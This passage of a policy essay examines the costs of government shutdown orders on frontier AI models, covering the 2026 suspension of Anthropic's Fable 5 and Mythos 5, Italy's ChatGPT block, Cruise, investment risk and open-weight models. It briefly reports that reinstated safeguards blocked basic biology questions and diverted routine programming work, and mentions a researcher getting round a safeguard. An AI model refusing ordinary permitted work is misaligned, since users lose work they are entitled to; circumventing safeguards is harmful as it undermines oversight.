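There may have been another reason. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* mentions reports that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. That fear would be a better reason to restrict Mythos than to withdraw Fable.

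The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the letter suited this case. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. It is also unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a question over the internet, since the user never receives the model's parameters.

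On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

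### What Anthropic and its customers lost

Before the order, Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the company's stock-market filing. That is about $120 million a day, so 18 days without any revenue would have cost about $2.2 billion. The real loss must have been far smaller, because the company's other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been out for only three days.

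FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated that the order would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Its central forecast of annualised revenue for May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the order, mainly because Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, ran on models that the order did not affect. Anthropic's accounts would be better evidence than a forecast. Webull's *Anthropic's IPO* says that the Financial Times reported slower revenue growth in June, which could be partly due to the order but could also have many other causes. Anthropic later priced its share offering on 18 November, though investors now had to allow for the chance of another order.

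The most detailed figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that developers use to send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, calculated each company's weekly share of the text that users sent.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic, by week | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai, China) | DeepSeek (China) | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
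| 2–8 June | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 June | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 June | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| 23–29 June | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% | 7.3% |

The article's figures only partly support its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers. Z.ai released a much better model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable's price, and would have gained users that month whatever the Commerce Department did. DeepSeek lost more market share than Anthropic did between the first week and the last, though no government had restricted it. The daily figures for GLM's older model imply that GLM already had nearly 2 per cent of the market in early June. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5 per cent between the week of Fable's release and the end of June, but it was still about a fifth higher than in the week before the release.

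OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, because they don't have to change supplier. Banks with direct contracts and long approval processes would have switched less. The data therefore suggest a modest loss of business among the customers most likely to leave.

Some customers had more trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that called the suspended models and reroute or disable it. It warned that even moving to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next model down, might require companies to recheck contracts and data rules. Nobody has added up the staff time this work takes.

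Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up whose developers work in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Its complaint, as quoted in Business Today (2026), called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is hard to accept at face value, because the company had used Fable 5 for three days and could still use Opus 4.8. Its better argument was that a firm falls behind rivals that have the newest model and may not catch up, but the order took Fable from its rivals too.

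Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the new safeguards blocked basic biology questions and sent routine programming work to Opus 4.8. Users also objected to Anthropic's own decision to limit how much of their subscription they could use on Fable. On 12 July, nearly two weeks after the government's order ended, the programmer Willison (2026) urged Anthropic to keep Fable on its subscription plans permanently, writing that OpenAI was winning users because of uncertainty about access to the model.

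OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026) describe this as a consequence of the pressure on Anthropic in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. An executive order that month had separately set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release, so the Fable case may not explain all of the delay. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. The delay lasted weeks at most, but it shows that an informal request can delay a company's release without an order.

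The evidence on foreign buyers is mostly statements. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Business Today ran a headline about India backing 12 AI projects "after" the ban, but that does not show that the ban was the cause. The only large customer known to have moved most of its work elsewhere was a US agency, the Pentagon, and it was already leaving before the order. Fortune (2026) later reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models because of an earlier quarrel over military use.

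### What the June order shows about a shutdown law

Neither of the bills before Congress would have led to exactly the same order. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a past incident, and a researcher getting round a safeguard would not qualify. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act comes closer because it covers help with cyber weapons, but only help that is not publicly available, so Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same would have been a legal defence. Anthropic would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the flaw first. The Commerce Department could also have suspended Fable for both Americans and foreigners, without making the company sort customers by nationality.

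A statutory order could still cost more than the June one. A provisional order under Section 8 could last 45 days, two and a half times as long, without court review. In June, the department suspended only a company's two newest models, which left its good older ones available. An order covering everything a developer sells, or the closure of a data centre under the British proposal, would leave customers much worse off.

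The June cutoff also showed that rejecting shutdown laws would not remove the risk of a shutdown. Some of the damage came from using the wrong kind of control. Rozenshtein notes that a control on foreign nationals could bar the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Economists have studied an earlier, cruder case more carefully. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales. The next day it blocked ChatGPT for everyone with an Italian internet address. It reopened the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data in training.

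Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, produced the first estimate within weeks. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France. Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 per cent less likely to publish a new version of their software in the first two working days, and then recovered. Such releases are rare, so the probability on a given day fell by about one percentage point. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

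The economists then replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant effect on overall output, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (bug reports and other tasks). Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The economists suggest that these programmers had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise.

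Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared Italy with France and Portugal over 16 weeks, using data on 88,022 GitHub users. They counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, and found that Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 per cent while ChatGPT was blocked, then returned to normal after the block ended. Over a month of 20 working days, the fall comes to about a day and a quarter of work per programmer, averaged over all programmers, including those who never used ChatGPT.

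Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. That can't be the whole explanation, because the weekly estimates from Bonabi and colleagues show the largest fall, about 8 per cent, in the first week, which the other study largely covers. The difference in measurement may matter more, since Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, which would miss someone who worked every day but did less. The most reasonable reading of both studies seems to be that there was a small loss of output, which ended when access returned.

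Users quickly looked for ways round the block. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a connection from firewalls, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. Searches don't prove that people got round the block, and many employers forbid such tools on office computers, but Kreitmeir and Raschky think many people succeeded. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also kept working. The studies therefore measure the effect of blocking one website when users had several ways around the block.

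Share prices appeared to react far more strongly to the block. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted listed companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do and compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The most exposed Italian firms lost about 9 per cent of their value during the block relative to less exposed ones. WashU (2023), a university summary of the research, adds that new and small businesses did worse than large, established ones.

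Lost work cannot explain a fall of that size. A company worth 20 times its annual profit would lose less than half a per cent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Either investors expected much longer restrictions, or something else was depressing those shares. Bertomeu and colleagues prefer the first explanation, because prices did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But we would also expect no rebound if the block had little to do with the fall. Their tests against matched European firms and an earlier Italian credit warning make another cause less likely but do not rule it out. They found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole.

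*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published in a journal two years later, focuses on financial analysts. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for Italian shares also widened, which made trading more expensive. These losses were modest, but they affected people who may never have used ChatGPT.

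All these figures date from when ChatGPT was four months old. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion, across all its products, in September 2026. In 2023 most people typed questions into a web page and copied out the answers. Companies now build models into their sales systems, code and agents, so losing a model can stop a process that nobody is ready to do by hand. Customers also have many more models to choose from than Italians had then, so the loss from blocking one service may have grown much less than the loss from blocking all of them.

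### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company mostly owned by General Motors, did not survive its suspension. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California requires a permit to run driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend one immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. The department said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car.

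Two days later Cruise also halted its driverless cars in every other state, though California had no power to order that. By the end of the year its chief executive had resigned and the company had cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016.

That $10 billion is not the cost of the suspension. Cruise had already lost about $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, while its cars were still on the road. General Motors blamed the end of the business on the time and money needed to expand and on growing competition. Cruise's lack of candour also did separate damage, and it later paid a fine to settle a federal criminal charge over a false accident report. The suspension probably hastened the end of a business that was losing money quickly, but nobody can say whether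 Cruise would have lasted without it.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operated under the same rules and kept its permits. It opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. Its paid trips across all cities rose from about 10,000 a week in mid-2023 to 100,000 in August 2024 and more than 250,000 in April 2025. California's willingness to use its power did not stop Waymo from expanding there, although Waymo had also just lost its main rival.

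### Who bears the loss

Economists separate private loss, which falls on a particular company or person, from social loss, which is what remains after subtracting other people's gains. The difference is large when customers can switch providers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI work that is worth $150 to it and costs the provider $60 to supply. After a shutdown order, the customer spends $5 switching to a rival and pays $90 for work that is worth $130 to it and also costs $60 to supply.

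| | Before the order | After switching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First provider's profit | $40 | $0 | –$40 |
| Rival's profit | $0 | $30 | +$30 |
| Customer's net benefit | $50 | $35 | –$15 |
| Society | $90 | $65 | –$25 |

The first provider would report $100 of lost sales, four times the loss to society. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to Cruise. Much of what General Motors lost in future fares could go to Waymo, and passengers could take an ordinary taxi. Passengers mainly lost competition, because for a time they had only one driverless service to choose from. The Italian share prices may partly reflect a similar transfer. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block could have protected large companies from smaller rivals, which would help explain why the market as a whole barely moved. The code that Italian programmers did not write was a loss to society,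 because nobody else gained from its absence.

The cost of a shutdown also depends on whose losses a government counts. A developer who switched from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 in June may have lost little, and the world economy even less, but the revenue moved from an American company to a Chinese one. If the developer had switched to OpenAI instead, the United States would have lost almost nothing. An American opponent of shutdown orders can reasonably count sales lost to Chinese companies as a national loss, but not sales that move between American companies.

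Switching works less well when many customers need to switch at once, because rivals have a limited number of chips and might have to raise prices or turn people away. If an order covered several leading models, or the data centre that served both a customer's main supplier and its backup, the customer might have no substitute. For a hospital or a bank in that position, an hour without the system could cost far more than the AI itself, in which case the provider's lost revenue would understate the harm.

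## Does the threat of a shutdown order deter investment?

Investors could react to the threat of a shutdown order years before a government issues one, and they have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's IPO filing.

Opponents often argue in general terms that regulation deters investment. In *The high price of regulating AI*, published in the Washington Examiner, the economist Sebastien Laye argues that private investment gives the United States a decisive advantage over China and that constantly changing rules would waste it. He puts American private funding for AI in 2024 at about $400 billion, citing Stanford's AI Index, but the index's figure was $109 billion. He was also writing mainly about state laws, and would accept safety protocols and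 incident reporting for the few companies that train the largest models. His argument applies to shutdown orders only if a power that a government may never use could change what a company builds today. Economists have described two ways this could happen.

### Waiting for news

A company that spends money it can't recover gives up the chance to decide later, when it would know more. Economists call the value of that chance "option value." Because of it, a project that is only slightly profitable may be worth postponing. Ben Bernanke made this argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

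Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion while Congress debates a shutdown bill. The data centre will earn profits worth $13 billion if the bill fails, but only $6 billion if Congress passes a harsh version, which the company thinks is 30 per cent likely. Building now brings an expected gain of $0.9 billion (70 per cent of $13 billion, plus 30 per cent of $6 billion, minus the $10 billion cost). If the company waits a year, it can build only if the bill fails, which gives it a 70 per cent chance of gaining $3 billion, or $2.1 billion on average. Waiting is better by $1.2 billion, before subtracting the cost of delay.

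That $1.2 billion comes from the 30 per cent chance of avoiding a $4 billion loss. It would stay the same if the good outcome were worth $15 billion instead of $13 billion. Bernanke called this the "bad news principle", meaning that a company's decision whether to wait depends on how bad the bad outcomes could be.

The company should still build now if a year's delay would cost it more than $1.2 billion. Delay is expensive in AI because chips lose value quickly and rivals keep improving their models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use its models to speed up its own research, and a company that believes this will be reluctant to wait a year.

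Companies also benefit from delaying an investment only if they learn something useful in the meantime. A pending bill gives them a reason to wait, because within a year or two they will know whether it passed and what it says. Once a law is in force, the remaining uncertainty is about when an emergency might happen, and another year of waiting would tell them little about that. The risk of an order then makes every project somewhat less profitable, much as an insurance premium would, but doesn't favour building next year over this year. So a long debate over a shutdown law could delay more investment than the law itself.

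The amount investors would lose depends on what the order stops. If the government suspends one developer's model, they lose only the money spent on training it, because the owner of the chips can rent them to someone else. Closing a data centre, as the British amendment would allow, would also leave the chips idle.

### Promises a government may not keep

The second mechanism is the commitment problem. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using patents as one example. A government wants people to invent things, so it promises them a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to break its promise. Inventors can foresee this, and they invent less unless something holds the government to its promise.

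Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller applied the idea to telephone companies in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994). Suppose a phone network needs $140 million a year, $100 million to repay the cost of building it and $40 million to run it. Once the company has built it, the government can cut prices until revenue falls to $60 million. The company will keep operating because $60 million still covers its running costs, but it will never recover the full cost of construction. A company that expects this won't build the network.

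Levy and Spiller compared telephone regulation in five countries, including Jamaica. In the 1960s Jamaica gave a regulator wide discretion over prices. Disputes followed, investment suffered, and in the 1970s the state took over the telephone company. Investment recovered after Jamaica privatised the company again in the late 1980s, under a licence that guaranteed a range of returns. Levy and Spiller concluded that investors need limits on what a regulator may do, obstacles to changing those limits, and courts or other institutions that enforce them.

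Forcing phone companies to cut prices pleases voters, but shutting down a popular AI model annoys its users and brings the government little benefit unless the model is dangerous. Officials have more reason to abuse the threat of a shutdown than the shutdown itself, because they could use the threat to win concessions on something else.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes it realistic to worry that a government would use a shutdown power to threaten a company. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory,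 but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. In a dispute like this, a minister who could also suspend the company's models would have a much stronger threat to make.

### How large is the expected loss?

A simple formula gives the expected yearly loss from shutdown orders as a share of revenue:

h × (D/365 + c)

Here h is the chance of an order in any year, D is its length in days, and c is the share of a year's revenue that the company loses for good because customers don't return. The formula applies to orders that stop all of a company's sales. If an order stops only some of them, D/365 should be multiplied by the share of sales stopped.

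Suppose a developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of receiving a shutdown order, and would lose 5 per cent of a year's revenue after the order ends. A 45-day order, the longest provisional order under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, would also cost it 12.3 per cent of a year's revenue while the order lasts, for a total of 17.3 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of an order, the expected loss is about 0.9 per cent of revenue a year. For 135 days, the longest a developer could be under orders before the first renewal, the expected loss is about 2.1 per cent.

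Both assumptions have some basis. In the roughly four years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the US government has once ordered one of about five leading American developers to cut off models. That is one order in 20 company-years, or 5 per cent a year per company. Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could be well under 1 per cent or as high as 25 per cent, and it may rise as models become more dangerous. The assumed loss of customers is close to the fall in Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter after the June order, although that fall may have been temporary.

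| Assumptions | Yearly chance of an order (h) | Days (D) | Revenue lost for good (c) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order as long as the one in June 2026 | 5% | 18 | 5% | 0.5% |
| One provisional order | 5% | 45 | 5% | 0.9% |
| Provisional and final orders | 5% | 135 | 5% | 2.1% |
| Many customers never return | 5% | 45 | 50% | 3.1% |
| Orders are common | 20% | 45 | 5% | 3.5% |
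| Long, common orders and many lost customers | 20% | 135 | 50% | 17.4% |

Only the scenario in the last row would make most investors reconsider, and it requires several bad things to happen at once. But measuring the loss against revenue understates the harm, because a company still has to pay for its computing during a shutdown. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter as 11 per cent. If its costs didn't fall, losing 0.9 per cent of revenue would take about 8 per cent of its profit. For a mature company with a margin of 35 per cent, it would take about 2.5 per cent.

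The harm from a shutdown also depends on a company's cash reserves. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion equals about $67 billion a year, so 135 days without sales would cost it roughly $25 billion. It had $131 billion on hand before it went public. A company that barely met the revenue threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act and had borrowed heavily to buy chips might not survive the same interruption, so its c would be close to 100 per cent.

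A permanent shutdown would cost investors far more than a temporary one. Suppose they value a company at 20 times its yearly profit because they want a 10 per cent return and expect profits to grow by 5 per cent a year. A 1 per cent yearly chance that the government closes the company forever has roughly the same effect as raising the required return to 11 per cent, which cuts the company's value by a sixth, to about 17 times its profit. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for its orders, so investors would have to estimate how likely an order was to be permanent.

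These figures also overstate what a law would add. Some orders would shut down models that would have been withdrawn anyway. A developer whose model had just caused a disaster would probably withdraw it, and if it didn't, customers and courts might force it to. When judging a shutdown law, h should therefore be the amount by which the law raises the chance of a shutdown.

### Other risks that AI investors accept

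Investors in AI companies already face large swings in value. News of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter lowered its expected valuation by about 4 per cent in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, according to Mowshowitz. The company's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of public trading, and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They fell 13 per cent that day without any government order.

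Before the order in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, considered Anthropic's dependence on its computing suppliers a risk that the share price would have to reflect. Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Such a disruption could reduce Anthropic's sales for much longer than 135 days.

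The danger that shutdown laws address is also a risk to investors. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An order that prevented such an incident could save shareholders more than it cost them. Shareholders in rival companies might benefit even more, since one developer's disaster could bring restrictions on all developers.

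### Evidence from other policies

Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis provided the best-known evidence that uncertain policy reduces investment, in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). They counted articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and some aspect of policy, and turned the counts into a monthly index. When the index rose, companies that depended more on federal contracts for their revenue had more volatile share prices and invested less than other companies.

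Baker, Bloom and Davis estimated that a rise in policy uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall of about 6 per cent in investment across the whole economy. That estimate is less convincing than the comparison between companies, because a financial crisis can both create uncertainty about policy and reduce investment for other reasons. The period included fights over taxes, health care and the federal debt limit, all of which affected far more companies than a shutdown law would. The study makes it plausible that AI developers would invest less if they feared arbitrary orders, but we can't infer from it how much less.

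In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology start-ups in the EU with those in the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Relative to the American start-ups, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

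Those effects are large, but they cover only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. A relative fall can also result from a boom in America. In later work on the "localness" of venture investment, the same economists found that distant investors pulled back more than local ones, who perhaps found the new rules easier to judge. Garrett Johnson's review *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022) concluded that most studies of the regulation had found harm to companies. Johnson also warned that suitable comparison groups are hard to find, because the regulation also applies to American companies with European customers.

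The regulation is a poor model for a shutdown order. It created permanent duties for almost every business that handles personal data, and the start-ups that Jia, Jin and Wagman studied had little money for lawyers. A shutdown order would be rare and would apply to only a handful of very large companies. The result is more relevant to start-ups that build products on a frontier model, because investors might worry that these start-ups would lose access to the model, much as investors in 2018 worried about losing access to data.

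### What investors did after June 2026

The June order directly tested how investors react when a government cuts off a frontier model. Three days later, the risk consultancy RANE (2026) predicted in the headline of an assessment that the controls would chill the American AI industry. Anthropic was still private, so it had no daily share price to show how investors reacted that week, but its fundraising before and after the order gives a rougher idea.

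In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). On 18 November it priced its public offering at $83 a share, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares finished their first day 17 per cent above the offer price, even though the wider market fell (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, 2026).

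ABC News valued the company at about $1.75 trillion that evening, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion. Both used a share price of about $97, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, about 18 billion and 13.4 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. Private valuations usually include those shares, so it is fairer to compare $965 billion in May with $1.5 trillion in November, a rise of 55 per cent. About $81 billion of the increase was cash from the sale itself.

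Investors also put money into other companies exposed to AI. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June, the same month as the order, and ended its first day worth $2.1 trillion, though that value also reflected its rocket and satellite businesses. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips for data centres, raised $26.5 billion in July. Investors who expected governments to halt the growth of AI would have had little reason to pay so much for shares in its suppliers.

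All this rules out the claim that one order, or the two bills introduced in July, would frighten investors away from frontier AI, but there could still be a smaller effect. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, which could hide a discount for political risk. A discount of 5 per cent on $1.5 trillion would be $75 billion, almost as much as the company raised. The order was also short and covered only two models, which may have reassured investors.

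Anthropic warned investors about the risk in its prospectus. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company described the June restrictions, said similar actions could follow, and said it could suffer "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome. Zhou adds that the company said new restrictions could last longer or extend to other models. The company also warned that stricter rules in the West could help competitors in less regulated countries.

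Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely the events are, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count, and include catastrophe caused by the company's own products. The wording better shows which kind of government action worried Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and said it might face enforcement that similar rivals would escape. Those are fears of unfair treatment, the commitment problem Levy and Spiller found among phone companies.

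### Could a law with limits reduce the risk?

Kydland and Prescott's argument also applies to governments that promise to leave AI companies alone. If a model were about to cause a catastrophe, almost any government would try to stop it, even if that government had promised not to intervene and had no law written for the purpose.

In June officials turned to export controls and issued an order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export controls of this kind, so investors could hardly have predicted it from past cases. The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic, and it set no end date that the company could give its customers. Wingrove and Metz reported that the company was soon working with officials on a framework for future cases, which suggests that it wanted to know the rules in advance.

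Governments may have powers stronger than a shutdown order. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the US government could take control of Anthropic by seizing two special shares that carry most of the votes but no claim on profits. The Constitution requires "just compensation" for seized property, but Porcaro thinks the price of those shares might be far below the company's full value. He admits that this legal approach would be novel, that shareholders would sue, and that courts might be sceptical. Even so, Congress's rejection of a shutdown bill would not by itself protect a company from government control.

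Whether a statute would lower the risk depends on how often officials would use it and whether it would replace their older powers. Suppose that without a statute there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an improvised order that stops all of a company's revenue for 90 days. The company also permanently loses a further 10 per cent of a year's revenue because customers do not know when the order will end. The expected loss is about 1.7 per cent of revenue a year. If a statute replaced those orders with equally rare orders that lasted 45 days and lost the company 5 per cent in customer revenue, the expected loss would halve. But a power designed for emergencies is easier to use than one borrowed from export law. If the statute made orders twice as frequent, the benefit to investors would disappear. If officials used the new power as well as the old ones, the expected loss would rise to 2.6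 per cent.

The two American bills differ on whether the shutdown power would be exclusive. Section 8 is meant to be the only federal power of its kind, so it should replace some improvised orders, though the Commerce Department might still use export controls by citing concerns about foreign access. The AI Kill Switch Act would add its power to the existing ones, and its internal appeal would do little to reassure investors who fear being singled out. Time limits, independent review and compensation could reassure them more, but would somewhat limit the government's freedom to act.

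Investors have not shown that they would pay much for clearer rules. They bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares while the government could still use the vague powers it had used in June. If those powers lowered the share price only a little, a better statute could not raise it much. Clear rules don't remove every worry either. The White House's framework for checking models before release is more predictable than a letter sent late on a Friday afternoon, but according to Stanciuc, Anthropic's list of risks includes that framework too.

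## Do shutdown laws discourage research and open-weight models?

A research group with a single project can't spread the risk of a shutdown order across many companies, as investors can, and neither can a developer that wants to publish its model. Opponents of shutdown laws fear a chilling effect, since either might give up useful work because of a power that the government never uses.

### Copies that nobody can recall

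Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a law requiring them to be able to stop every copy amounts to a ban on open-weight models. A law that covers only the copies they control still lets them publish, but the published copies will keep running in an emergency. California's legislature started with the first version in SB 1047 and ended with the second.

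The American bills of 2026 mostly leave published copies alone, though one of them is unclear. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer their technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". It probably wouldn't cover a company that only published models, because a download takes the model off the developer's servers and so isn't very similar to those mechanisms. But it could cover a company that published a model and also sold access to it. That company would have to be able to "shut down such technology", and the bill does not limit this to copies under the company's control. Read literally, this repeats the flaw in the early drafts of SB 1047. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consider how companies make their parameters available when updating the bill's definitions each year, but the bill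 doesn't say how that should affect the definitions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no shutdown duty, so it cannot ban publication through one. It says that some changes, such as releasing a model's parameters, may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also block a release in advance by suspending the model's deployment. After a release, an order could make the developer take down its own download page, but it would not normally bind outsiders who already have copies unless they knowingly act in concert with the developer.

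A shutdown law protects people less if it leaves published copies alone. In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building*, CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, says that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025. The model's parameters could still be downloaded for free from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and elsewhere. Italy was concerned about privacy, so the downloads did not defeat the ban's purpose. In an emergency over a dangerous model, though, the same measure would cut off ordinary users but barely hinder an attacker, who could run a downloaded copy.

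The effect of a shutdown order depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. CEPS puts the gap at about six months and cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3 per cent on the Arena leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer, so two models with similar scores could still differ widely in hacking ability. If the six-month estimate is right, an order against a closed model would leave plenty of time to fix a flaw or stop an attack in progress, but it would only briefly delay the spread of an ability that is dangerous no matter who has it.

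Nobody can recall a published model, so a shutdown order works best before publication, when officials have test results but no record of harm. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a past incident, so it would rarely help at that stage. The FRONTIER Act would allow an early order. A minister would have more reason to give one to a company about to publish a model than to a company offering the same model from its own servers, because in the second case the minister could wait for better evidence and still be able to act. Developers of open-weight models would therefore face a higher risk of a mistaken order, even under a law that does not forbid publication.

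CEPS proposes legal duties for websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. An order under the FRONTIER Act might already bind a website that knew of the order and kept hosting the developer's page. Restricting these websites would slow a model's spread, but people could still get it from other websites and file-sharing networks.

A ban on publication would prevent further copies, but researchers would lose a good deal. In its 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz argued that open-weight models make AI more transparent to governments and the public and lower barriers to entering the market. The firm invests in such models, but its point about transparency is a good one. Researchers with their own copy can study how a model works internally, repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and keep working if an order takes the hosted version offline. Researchers without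 a copy depend on the developer for access. According to CEPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos, and the June order then showed that the US government could end such access overnight.

### Would small developers and universities be covered?

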